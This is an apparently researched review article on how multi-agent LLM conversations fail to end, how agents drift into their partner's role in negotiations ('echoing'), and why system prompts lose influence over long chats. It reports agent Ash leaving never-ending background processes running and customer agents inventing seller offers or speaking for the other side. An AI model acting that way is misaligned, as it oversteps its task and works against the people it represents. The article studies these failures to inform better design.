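| Outside moderator | A separate model or a person decides | The moderator can misjudge what it sees |

Only the user can send CAMEL's stop word, so the assistant has no way to end a courtesy loop. The word also ends the chat whether or not the work is good, so the trader can declare a program finished when no one has run it. If the software finds the word with a simple text search, the chat could also end when an agent only mentions it, for example in a promise to use it later.

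Giving both agents a tool to end the conversation would solve the assistant's problem, and the seven-turn result for Opus 4 suggests that agents will use one. It would also create more chances to stop by mistake. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of wrongly ending an unfinished task each time it writes. In a 20-message conversation, each agent writes 10 times. If only one agent can stop, the chance of an early ending is 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If either can, it rises to 33 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰). Requiring both to agree would reduce this risk, but then either agent could keep the other in the conversation by continuing to talk.

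Anthropic's tests offer some evidence that models stop selectively. The company let Opus 4 end conversations with 850 simulated users and looked at which ones it ended before the seventh turn. The model most often left conversations involving requests for harmful content and rarely left those about coding or legal advice. In one example, it wrote a final reply to an abusive user and closed the conversation with a tag in the same message. However, these users were still asking for things, so the test did not measure whether the model could tell a finished project from an unfinished one.

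Giving agents a way to stay silent may be enough to end these exchanges. OpenClaw, the framework behind *Agents of Chaos*, wakes each agent every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the agent writes a fixed phrase that the software discards. Using the same kind of phrase in a chat would let an agent leave a goodbye unanswered without permanently closing the conversation.

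An agent that can stop won't necessarily do so. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs that would run forever. Asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly warned that they would waste resources and that the programs would be hard to shut down later. It then left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

A message limit is a good backstop because it doesn't depend on the agents' judgment, but the agents can still do most of their reading after the work is done. Suppose a pair finishes its work in 12 equally long messages, then exchanges very short goodbyes until it reaches a limit of 40. A model rereads all the earlier messages before writing each new one, so the first 12 messages involve 66 readings (0 + 1 + ... + 11). The 28 goodbyes involve at least 336 (28 × 12), or about 84 percent of the total. A lower limit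 would reduce this waste, but it would also cut off longer tasks. Nor does a limit help an agent stuck on a repeated step finish its task.

A repetition detector can act sooner. Simply comparing messages would catch two models that copy each other word for word, and probably Opus 4.6's single-emoji exchanges. It would miss much of Mythos Preview's circular talk, which stayed coherent and did not necessarily repeat sentences. A detector that compares meanings would catch more of that talk, but it might also interrupt a programmer who reports similar test results after each legitimate change.

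The negotiation system in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* uses fixed rules to detect a deadlock, then resets the agent's state instead of asking the agent to refine its last attempt. A reset suits a repeated step better than ending the chat does, because it removes the failed pattern from the context and lets the agent try again, but agents in a courtesy loop would have nothing left to try.

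An outside moderator can read messages for meaning without taking part in the conversation. *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (2024), which generated training conversations between two agents, used a separately prompted model as the moderator. After each exchange, the model read the latest message from each agent and answered with a single token naming the part of a conversation they came from. If the answer was "end", the software closed the chat. This check takes little compute and can recognize a goodbye, but two messages are weak evidence of whether the agents have done what they set out to do.

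The moderator also has to stay out of the conversation. Seymour Cash had authority over Claudius and targets to enforce, but it had to answer Claudius's messages like any other agent, and it joined the all-night chats. Anthropic eventually solved this with what it calls "more aggressive prompting", but does not give the wording.

People can also misjudge whether agents are stuck in a loop on their own. Before the relay experiment, the owner of Ash and Flux saw them replying to each other endlessly, panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them talking.

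## Do newer models still take over their partner's role?

The role flips in CAMEL came from gpt-3.5-turbo, so they don't show whether better models keep to their roles. The largest test of newer models is a November 2025 study in which Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce had models up to GPT-5 negotiate with each other. They looked for echoing, in which an agent drops its own identity and speaks or decides as its conversation partner would. Only one agent has to change, so a customer agent that starts talking like a hotel clerk counts as echoing even if the hotel's agent carries on as before.

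### The negotiations

Most of the conversations were negotiations over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. One agent represented the customer and the other the seller, each with its own goals, private tools and scoring rule.

In a sample prompt from the hotel version, the customer wants one night in a king bed with Wi-Fi for at most $150. The customer gains a point for every dollar below that limit, 5 points for Wi-Fi, and 3 points each for breakfast and late checkout, so a $140 room with all three would be worth 21 points. The hotel's agent gains 10 points for making a booking, a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit, and small bonuses for better beds and extras. Both sides can gain from a deal, but their interests conflict on price. Either agent can end the conversation with a tool, and the software stops it once each agent has taken about 12 turns.

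Shekkizhar and colleagues built 22 versions of the customer from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta models, counting each reasoning setting separately. Each version faced three sellers, which ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, making 66 configurations. The study covers more than 2,500 conversations, including consultations between a doctor and a patient that served as a comparison without price negotiation.

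### How a customer starts to sound like a hotel

In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customer and GPT-5 played the hotel. The hotel offered a king room with breakfast and late checkout for $145, or $140 if the customer confirmed right away. The customer accepted $140 and gave its name as John Smith, and the hotel confirmed the reservation. The customer then wrote, "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" It repeated the booking details, added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" and asked whether it could help with anything else.

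This customer kept its role until the price was settled. The echo came after the booking, so it probably did no harm. Other echoes changed the deal itself. In a negotiation over battery cells, the seller said its catalog had no details for them. The customer, OpenAI's o3 at its highest reasoning setting, then took the supplier's side, saying "we can meet your requirements" and inventing a formal offer of 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, with a delivery time.

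Formally, agent *i* echoes when it writes a message whose language or decisions fit its partner's identity, *I*ⱼ, rather than its own, *I*ᵢ. To find such messages, Shekkizhar and colleagues had GPT-4o read each complete conversation, *H*, and return three values:

Judge(*H*, *I*ᵢ, *I*ⱼ) = (*σ*, *a*, *m*)

Here *σ* is 1 if the conversation contains echoing and 0 if it doesn't, *a* is the agent responsible, and *m* is the first message that shows it. The judge's instructions for hotel conversations list signs of echoing in a customer's messages, such as "We have availability" or a promise to welcome guests.

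The study reports that human reviewers checked 150 conversations and agreed with the judge on 91.1 percent. No whole number out of 150 gives that percentage, but 82 out of 90 does, and the other published figures also fit a sample of 90. Those figures imply that reviewers confirmed 39 of the 45 conversations the judge had flagged and found echoing in 2 of the 45 it had not flagged. Even the smaller sample is enough to show that the judge and the reviewers mostly agreed.

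When three models judged a separate sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28 percent of conversations, Claude Haiku in 40.9 percent and GPT-4.1 in 46.2 percent. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that their own rates may be too low, since they relied on GPT-4o, which flagged the fewest conversations. The human check gives little support for this. At the error rates it implies, if GPT-4o flagged 28 of 100 conversations, about 4 of those would be false alarms, and it would miss about 3 cases among the other 72. Human reviewers would then find roughly as much echoing as GPT-4o did.

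The judge also can't tell why a customer sounds like a hotel, which is a harder problem. In another conversation, the customer told the hotel, "I've saved that offer for you," and asked whether the hotel would like to finalize the booking. Hotel staff might say this, but so might a travel assistant reporting to its client. The customer's prompt said it was booking for a human, and the hotel's messages probably arrived under the "user" label, as a client's would. One Gemini 2.5 Pro customer wrote in its reasoning that it planned to provide the booking details "back to the user". Some of these agents may have been confused about whom they were talking to rather than whom they represented. That would not explain why the other customer welcomed Mr. Smith to the hotel.

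### Rates by model and setting

Average echoing rates in the negotiations ranged from about 5 to 70 percent, depending on the customer's model. Rates also varied with the kind of negotiation, so the table gives a range across the three kinds where available.

| Customer's or patient's model | Negotiations | Doctor and patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | None |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | None |
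| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 15–18%, the range for both Gemini 2.5 models |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |

OpenAI's newer GPT models echoed less than its older ones. But newer models don't always echo less, since the Llama models from 2024 echoed far less than Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, because the small Llama model did better in negotiations than several much larger models. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that training data and methods probably matter more.

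GPT-4o echoed in 58 percent of car sales, 25 percent of hotel bookings and 17 percent of supply negotiations. Rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also differed by about 43 percentage points between settings. The smaller gaps may be due to chance. Judging by the study's total, there were roughly 30 conversations per version of the customer in each setting, which is too few to separate 25 percent from 17 percent. GPT-4o's high rate in car sales is much less likely to be due to chance.

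Reasoning before each message barely helped. Models that reasoned first echoed in 32.8 percent of conversations, compared with 37.7 percent for models that did not. The rate was nearly the same at the low, medium and high reasoning settings (32.7, 32.8 and 32.9 percent). These averages cover different sets of models, but reasoning also helped little when the same models were compared with and without it.

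One possible explanation is that the reasoning dealt with prices, scores and politeness, and rarely with whether the next message suited the agent's role. More reasoning of this kind would not be expected to help. However, Shekkizhar and colleagues caution that the written reasoning often seemed to justify a decision the model had already made.

Most models echoed much less as patients than as customers, and many did not echo at all. Shekkizhar and colleagues think the doctor's clear authority may keep the two roles apart. The small Llama model was an exception, with a rate of 30 percent as a patient, well above its average as a customer. Echoing is harder to judge in a consultation because a patient may reasonably discuss test results. In one clear case, a patient running on Gemini 2.5 Flash told the doctor that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like", then interpreted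 its own symptoms.

### Why customers, and why so late?

The customer agent echoed more often than the seller agent in all three kinds of negotiation. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training makes models better at serving customers than at playing them. Their design may exaggerate the difference, since they tested many customer models against only three seller models, which they describe as echoing little. But two of those three, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, echoed often when they played customers, so the choice of sellers is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

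The wording of the hotel customer's prompt may also have contributed. It mentions a commission and includes the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments," although a customer has no rooms to assign. The hotel's prompt has a very similar line about flexibility in pricing and selling upgrades. The title "customer agent" could also suggest someone who works in customer service. A model that followed these instructions closely might reasonably talk like a booking agent.

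Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, with a median of 8. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so it usually started near the end. If it had been equally likely to start at any turn, the average would have been near turn 5. The risk therefore seems to have been lower early on, as it was for role flips in CAMEL. Conversations with echoing were only about one turn longer than those without it.

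Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the model's attention to its instructions may fade as the conversation grows. Role flipping could also start late because of how negotiations end. Once the hotel has confirmed a room, the customer agent has no more decisions to make, and the last message in its context is a clear example of how hotel staff talk. The agent can use the tool to leave, but if it writes a reply instead, it may copy that message. This seems to be what happened in Mr. Smith's case.

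An experiment could separate the two explanations by making some negotiations longer without changing how they end. Agents should start to echo before the deal closes if length is the cause, whereas the echoes should shift later with the closing stage if that stage is the cause. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 don't fit either explanation well, since their few echoes began around turn 3 or 4 on average.

### Successful deals with the wrong speaker

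Shekkizhar and colleagues scored only completed conversations, which made up 93.2 percent of all runs, to separate failures of identity from failures to reach a deal. A negotiation was complete when the agents had made a booking, sold a car or agreed on a contract. A benchmark that counts completed deals would therefore have recorded every echoing negotiation in the study as a success.

The restriction also leaves out failed runs, and nobody knows how often agents echoed in those. The effect on the overall figures can't be large, because only 6.8 percent of runs failed. If a third of the completed conversations contained echoing, the rate for all runs would be between 31 and 38 percent, depending on how many failed runs also contained it.

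It is less clear how much echoing harms the person the agent represents. In one car sale, the seller asked $35,500 for a Toyota and offered to add a backup camera for another $500. The customer, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, replied as if it were the dealer, saying it could include the camera "for you" and keep the total at $35,000. The seller called this a great deal and started the paperwork, so echoing saved the customer $1,000.

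A buyer would be happy with that result, but it depended on the seller not objecting. A more alert seller could have ignored the offer, and a customer that makes the dealer's offers could just as easily raise the price. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that the value of deals varied widely even within a single setup, but they do not report whether deals with echoing were worse for the customer than deals without it. That comparison would show whether echoing is a real financial risk or mostly just embarrassing.

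The people represented might not notice a bad deal either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel versions of an office market. In two versions, some people had agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and others had the weaker Haiku 4.5. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost identically, averaging 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The weaker model, rather than echoing, caused the lower prices, but if people overlook a gap like that, their complaints won't reliably reveal agents that bargain for the wrong side.

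### What reduced echoing

Shekkizhar and colleagues first tried stronger descriptions of the agent's identity. The shortest prompt identified it only as a customer agent. A longer one instructed it to act as someone who needed a room and wanted good value. The longest added that it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's success. Across these prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 percent of conversations. Results for the OpenAI models were mixed, and the overall improvement was modest.

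This is weaker evidence against prompting than it seems. The longest prompt specifies whose interests the agent should serve, but it does not forbid the agent to confirm bookings or welcome guests. It also says that the customer is booking "for yourself", while later instructions still say that the room is for a human. All three prompts kept the confusing line about room assignments. A prompt that removed these contradictions and described the forbidden behavior might have done better. However, the many flips in CAMEL under the instruction "Never instruct me!" suggest that the improvement might be limited.

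Reminding agents of their identity every few turns made matters worse. The software added a heading and a copy of the identity statement to the end of the agent's own last message in its history. Because the reminder appeared as the agent's own text, the agent began ending new messages the same way. One customer agent told the hotel that "Your reservation for Room 103 is confirmed", offered further help, and then printed the heading and the sentence "You are a customer agent." It repeated the reminder without correcting the echo. Shekkizhar and colleagues blame the visible, unnatural additions for disrupting the exchange. A reminder placed outside the agent's own messages might work better, but they did not report testing one.

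The most successful remedy required each agent to fill in a short form with two fields, "role" and "message". The software passed only the message to the other agent. If the model fills in the form in that order, it has to describe its own role immediately before it writes to its partner. With this format, echoing fell to about 9 percent.

That figure covers 24 configurations with GPT and Sonnet models. Shekkizhar and colleagues left out the Gemini models because of problems when they combined tools with structured output. They therefore never tested the role field on the models that echoed most, so the results don't show that it cut echoing from 70 percent to 9. Some of the GPT models also rarely echoed to begin with. The fair comparison is with the same models without the field, and the researchers describe that reduction as drastic but incomplete.

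The form does not check the answer, either. The model writes its own role description, so a confused customer agent could enter "hotel booking assistant" and continue. A designer could have the software fill in the role or reject a wrong one, though the agent might still write a message that doesn't match the role.

### Evidence since the study

Nobody appears to have repeated these negotiations independently, and there are no published echoing rates for models released in 2026. The available evidence comes from other tasks, and much of it covers models from 2025 or earlier.

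*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) is the closest to a replication. It used the same basic definition of echoing, but its conversations were between a client with a personal concern and a responder. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus each played both parts, which gave nine pairings. Human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82 percent of the sampled conversations, depending on the pairing. Echoing was most common when GPT-4o mini played the client, at 57 percent or more with every partner. In one example, a client who had asked for help with financial planning soon asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?"

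These rates come from a setup that makes confusion more likely, because both agents read a shared transcript whose fixed labels could not match both points of view. When Luo and Laban relabeled the history so that each agent saw its messages as its own, the annotators found no echoing in any pairing. Their automatic judge still flagged 3 to 24 percent of the relabeled conversations, depending on the pairing, which is a reason to be careful with rates based only on a model's judgment.

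Relabeling would probably not have fixed the Salesforce negotiations, because those agents seem to have had suitable labels already. Each agent kept its own version of the conversation, and the software that added identity reminders looked for the agent's past messages under the "assistant" label. Correct labels therefore seem necessary but not always sufficient. The tasks also differed in ways that could matter. Luo and Laban's responder had instructions to talk like an ordinary person and avoid structured advice, so the client had fewer professional phrases to copy, and there was no booking to confirm at the end.

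Other work is more favorable. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that models can maintain their assigned roles over many rounds of negotiation. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) argues that acting in line with an assigned role is a general property of models trained on dialogue. But its experiments used only Claude Haiku 4.5 and lasted at most four buyer-seller turns, which may be too short for most echoing to appear. The large gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also makes it risky to generalize from one model to others.

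Annotators for the customer-service benchmark *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found serious errors by the simulated customer in only 4 of 194 conversations. They counted an error as serious if it could make the task impossible, such as inventing identification details. If the customer briefly talked like the company's representative but still got the right service, that might not count, so echoing could still have been common.

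Anthropic's office market is similarly encouraging. In the version that decided the real exchanges, agents running on Opus 4.5 closed 186 deals, and one stayed in character as the down-on-his-luck cowboy its owner had requested. But Anthropic did not measure how well the agents kept their roles. One agent explained a delay by saying it had been busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a human instead of an agent acting for one. This is a lapse of identity but not echoing, because the agent did not take on its partner's role.

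Agents can also fail to keep their roles when they communicate by means other than text. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) tested models that talk to each other aloud in roles such as doctor and patient, and one of them, PersonaPlex, stayed in role in only about half of its runs. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) connected two models so that one could draw directly on the other's internal memory. The receiving model then claimed its partner's assignment as its own in about 49 percent of its answers, and never did so without the connection. A model that could not tell the two assignments apart and picked one at random would be wrong about as often.

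The most relevant result for a 2026 text model is about its internal states, not its messages. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations first as the user and then as the assistant. They used the average difference between its internal states in the two roles as a measure of the user role. Simulated users that scored higher on this measure behaved more like real users, but the scores fell over the course of a conversation. This decline is consistent with the late onset of echoing in the Salesforce negotiations, but it does not mean that the model has started to speak as its partner.

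## Why does a system prompt lose its hold in a long conversation?

Role flips in CAMEL and echoing in the Salesforce negotiations were both more common later in a conversation than at the start, possibly because the system prompt influences the model less as the conversation grows. Researchers call this instruction drift, a gradual decline in how well a model follows its system prompt over a conversation. Persona drift is one form of it.

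Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced the standard way to measure instruction drift in a 2024 study. They found drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested it happens because the model gives less and less attention to the system prompt.

### A test question in every round

Li and colleagues connected two copies of a chat model, each with its own system prompt, and let them talk for eight rounds of one message each. In one example, the agent under test is instructed to always reply in French, and its partner to respond with lots of joy. The partner opens with a stock question about celebrity culture.

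After the conversation ended, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a probe question, and had the agent answer again. For the French speaker, the probe might be a question about what a tourist should do in London. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating the probability that it was in French. Because the probes came afterward, they could not affect the conversation.

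Scoring with code takes few resources and is repeatable, but it only works for instructions that a program can check. Li and colleagues wrote 100 such prompts, covering languages, answer formats, multiple-choice answers, facts to remember and the agent's character. Some probes are meant to cause a lapse, such as asking the joyful agent to describe its most disappointing experience.

The main test used 200 conversations between copies of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, with randomly paired system prompts. The agent's average score fell significantly within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed its prompt better, but its score still fell by about 10 percent.

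The agent also began to follow its partner's instruction, which had never been in its context. A French-speaking agent whose partner was told to be cheerful might become steadily more cheerful itself. Li and colleagues measured this by asking the agent the partner's probe question and scoring the answer with the partner's program. This behavior resembles echoing, except that the agent picks up a way of writing rather than its partner's side of a deal. The agent also drifted when its partner had no system prompt, so drift did not require a competing instruction.

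### The prompt's share of attention

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head assigns a weight to every token so far and takes a weighted average of the information those tokens carry. The weights add up to 1, so if one part of the context gets more weight, the rest gets less.

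Li and colleagues tracked the total weight on the system prompt. If *α*ᵢ is the weight on token *i* when the model writes the token at position *t*, and the prompt is *n* tokens long, then the prompt's share is

*π*(*t*) = *α*₁ + *α*₂ + ... + *α*ₙ

If an attention head spread its weight evenly over all tokens, a 100-token system prompt would get 10 percent of the weight in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2.5 percent in a context of 4,000. Its share would shrink with every new token, no matter who wrote it.

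In 12 conversations with the smaller Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues found that *π*(*t*) stayed almost flat while the agent wrote a message, but was sharply lower in the agent's next message, after the partner had spoken. The partner's text therefore seemed to matter more than length itself. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for drift, because the published curves are for a single attention head and the drift scores came from the 70B model.

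Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a geometric argument. They treat each token's list of numbers as an arrow and assume that the system prompt's arrows all point in roughly the same direction, inside a narrow cone. A weighted average of arrows inside the cone also lies inside it. If the model's other operations keep arrows in the cone as well, every token the model writes will stay in or very near it. The partner's words can point elsewhere. Each time they do, the cone needed to hold the whole conversation gets wider, and the prompt occupies a smaller part of it.

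The proof covers a simplified model that lacks some of a real model's components. It also assumes that the remaining operations keep arrows in the cone, which is much of what needs explaining. In a related result, random tokens from the partner almost certainly spread the cone over the whole space, but only after more than 4*D* tokens, where *D* is the length of each list. For Llama 2 70B, *D* is 8,192, so this would take over 32,000 tokens, about eight times the model's context window. The argument makes the drops plausible but doesn't predict their size.

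Li and colleagues write that their data show "merely the co-occurrence" of fading attention and drift. A third factor, such as a growing amount of English text in the French speaker's context, could cause both. Testing whether attention is the cause requires changing it and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes too.

### Three ways to strengthen the prompt

Li and colleagues did this with a method called split-softmax, named after the function that turns a head's raw scores into weights. It raises the prompt's share from *π* to *π*ᵏ, where *k* is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Every weight changes as follows:

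*α*′ᵢ = (*π*ᵏ / *π*) × *α*ᵢ for tokens in the system prompt

*α*′ᵢ = ((1 − *π*ᵏ) / (1 − *π*)) × *α*ᵢ for all other tokens

Suppose the prompt has 10 percent of the attention (*π* = 0.1) and *k* is 0.5. The prompt's share more than triples, to 0.1⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.316. The rest of the context falls from 0.9 to 0.684, so each of its weights shrinks to 76 percent of its old value. If *π* later halves to 0.05, the adjusted share falls only to 0.224, a drop of 29 percent instead of 50. Split-softmax therefore slows the decline in attention but doesn't stop it.

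They compared it with two existing methods. Prompt repetition inserts the system prompt again before some of the partner's messages. Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice for every token, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

log *p*′ = log *p*₀ + *γ* (log *p*₁ − log *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is a token's probability without the prompt, *p*₁ is its probability with the prompt, and *γ* sets the strength of the prompt's effect. If the prompt raises the probability of a French word fourfold, from 0.05 to 0.2, a *γ* of 1.5 raises it to 0.05 × 4¹·⁵ = 0.4. The software then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

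Any of these methods can make a model follow its prompt so single-mindedly that it gets worse at everything else. Li and colleagues therefore also gave the agent questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, in the fourth round of the conversation. They compared the methods at settings that cost the same amount in MMLU score. Split-softmax kept the agent at least as close to its instructions as the other two did for the same loss. When each method cost about 0.5 in MMLU score, they worked best at different times:

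| Method | What it changes | When it worked best | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-softmax | Attention weights | Early rounds | Needs access to the model's internals |
| Prompt repetition | The text in the context | Later rounds | Uses up context |
| Classifier-free guidance | Probabilities of the next token | The first round | Runs the model twice |

This comparison used only one model and five system prompts, one from each category, so the ranking could differ with other prompts or models. It shows that more attention to the prompt improves adherence, but it does not prove that fading attention caused the drift, because increasing attention could help even if the drift had another cause.

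Other researchers have since developed similar methods, which *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) groups under the term "attention steering". One of them, from Venkateswaran and Contractor's *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), adjusts the attention weights as the model writes so that a marked instruction keeps at least a chosen share of the attention. In principle, this would prevent the decline that split-softmax only slows.

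*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) tests the cause more directly. Xiang gave small models pairs of different prompts followed by identical text, then measured how far apart the model's internal states remained. In most layers of the trained models, the difference shrank roughly as *t*^(−0.55) to *t*^(−0.7), where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. With an exponent of −0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter each time *t* grows tenfold. It shrank about as fast when the prompts were two unrelated sentences as when they differed by one word.

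Adding enough attention to the prompt to offset its shrinking share stopped this decay in models early in their training. In conversations, extra attention tended to improve adherence, though it could also make the model repeat the instruction in its answers. These results support a causal role for attention, but the largest model had only about 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang also warns that raw attention weights can be misleading, since models often put a lot of weight on the very first token without getting much information from it. Because the system prompt comes first, a measure like *π*(*t*) may partly reflect this tendency.

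### Longer conversations and larger models

The evidence on whether larger models drift less is mixed. Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* that larger models drift more. In their study, pairs of agents discussed 36 personal questions that psychologists use to help strangers become close. After every 12 questions, each agent filled in 14 questionnaires, which together measured 40 traits and attitudes. For Llama 3.1 8B, 23 of the 40 showed no significant change during the conversation, compared with 6 for the 70B version and 7 for the 405B version.

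The small models may have been stable because they often said that they were an AI and explained the topic instead of talking about themselves. The larger ones invented memories and feelings, which then became part of the context and could affect later answers. Most of these agents had no assigned identity, so the result doesn't show that models forget a system prompt. When Choi and colleagues assigned personas, the 405B model kept 10 or 16 traits stable, depending on the type of persona, while GPT-4o went from 5 stable traits to 2 or 6.

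Larger models seem to hold assigned characters better. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They argue that studies with two agents mix up the effect of length with the agents' effect on each other. To avoid this, they wrote or collected all the user's messages in advance. They then cut each dialogue off at ten points and added the same test questions at each.

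The characters faded in every model, even though all the dialogues fit within the models' context windows. Larger models lost less of the character. The characters also faded faster when the user asked for things like recipes and travel plans than when the user interviewed them, even after Luz de Araujo and colleagues accounted for the number of tokens. A request for a shortbread recipe gives a model playing HAL 9000 less reason to sound like HAL than a question about HAL's past does.

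Models from 2026 still drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages. After every four messages, a panel of the same four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Leins and colleagues also tested several reminders, which they placed in the agent's context for one reply and then removed.

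| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline after message 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | (baseline) |
| Two sentences pointing back to the persona | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| The full persona description | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the behaviors that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Each range in the table covers two schedules, one with reminders at fixed points and one with reminders only after the score had changed. The choice of schedule made no consistent difference.

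The fall from 27.5 to 7.6 probably overstates the loss of character. The judges saw only four messages at a time, so a student who had already described a lost homework assignment and moved on would score lower without acting differently. A real student's symptoms might also become less visible over a conversation, and the study has no human comparison. These problems affect every row of the table, so they do not explain why some reminders worked better than others.

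Drift may eventually level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three open models play customers and measured how far their predictions departed from those of GPT-4.1. The gap stayed within a fairly narrow range, and reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 generally reduced it. Dongre and colleagues interpret the narrow range as an equilibrium, partly because large gaps tended to shrink on the next turn. Random noise would produce the same tendency, since a lower measurement usually follows an unusually high one. The conversations also lasted only about ten turns, so the gap could still grow in longer ones.

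### Cases that fading attention does not explain

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) found in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* that conversations of equal length can weaken a prompt by different amounts, so its shrinking share of the context cannot be the only cause. They gave four open models an instruction, such as to answer in bullet points, followed by up to 49 turns of prepared conversation and a final test question. The earlier replies all obeyed the instruction in one version of the conversation and all broke it in another.

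Models followed the instruction much more often when the earlier replies had obeyed it, and the gap mattered more as the conversation grew. At 50 turns, the average length of the two versions of the conversation differed by less than 5 percent, so the instruction made up nearly the same share of the text in both. The difference was in the example set by the earlier replies. After an agent has answered in French for 20 rounds, the French answers in its context can keep it speaking French even if the original instruction has little influence left. For the same reason, one lapse into English can make the next more likely.

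In *ContextEcho*, a study of 57 real coding sessions, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found that length does not explain much of the drift. They copied each session at several points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language. In a new chat, a model might say that it has no preferences, but after a coding session it might name Python. The researchers compared the answer after a coding session with the model's answer after meaningless filler text of the same length. When they tested one session on 23 models, 17 moved away from their usual manner by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

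Across all the sessions, the effect was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly later. A closer look at the start of one session showed that some models changed almost immediately, others took tens of steps, and one barely changed. A slow loss of attention can't explain a change that appears almost at once and then stops growing. Attention could still be part of the mechanism, since the real session may draw more of it than filler does, but length alone is not the cause.

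This study measures a model's default manner rather than an assigned role, and the size of the effect is uncertain. Five models rated the same answers, and their ratings differed even on whether the average change was positive or negative. The ratings were more consistent on which models changed most. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, so reading a long context does not always cause drift.

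Conversation length also doesn't easily explain the few echoes that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 produced around turn 3 or 4 of the Salesforce negotiations. Even though a prompt's share of attention can fall quickly at first, because the first few messages may be longer than the prompt, the prompt was only a few messages back and most models were still in role at that point.

The reminders that Leins and colleagues tested point to another gap in the attention account. Repeating the full persona put it right before the agent's next reply, where it should be easy to use. Scores stopped falling while the reminder was there, but they rose by less than a point on average and did not return to their starting level. Instructions about specific behaviors worked far better. An agent may therefore have its persona in recent context and still not work out how a distractible student would answer the latest question.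 The comparison somewhat favors the specific instructions, because the monitor that wrote them used the same questionnaire as the judges.

Even a method that doesn't rely on attention to a prompt can weaken during a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) describes a technique that adjusts the model's internal state at every token, so the adjustment doesn't get further away as the conversation grows. Over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation, the technique still scored 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked separately. The earlier messages seem to compete with the adjustment, but the basic version had not been trained on conversations with earlier turns, which may also have lowered its score.

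Some apparent drift comes from an unclear prompt, which more attention to the prompt would not fix. In the trading simulations of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), GPT-5 Mini sometimes strayed from its goal under a prompt that did not say whether it had to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held. When the prompt spelled this out, the model kept to its goal consistently.

Fading attention also does not explain what replaces the prompt. Llama 2 moved toward its partner's instruction. The fictional characters moved toward the way each model writes without a persona, and by the last round the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's writing from the model's own had fallen by 41 percent. This shift also made the models refuse more harmful requests, so losing a character was not always bad. In the coding sessions, models instead moved away from their usual manner.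 *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found the most drift in conversations about philosophy and therapy and very little in those about coding. A weaker prompt lets other influences affect the model more, but the direction of the drift depends on the model's training and on what else is in the conversation.

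## Does the trained assistant character pull agents out of role?

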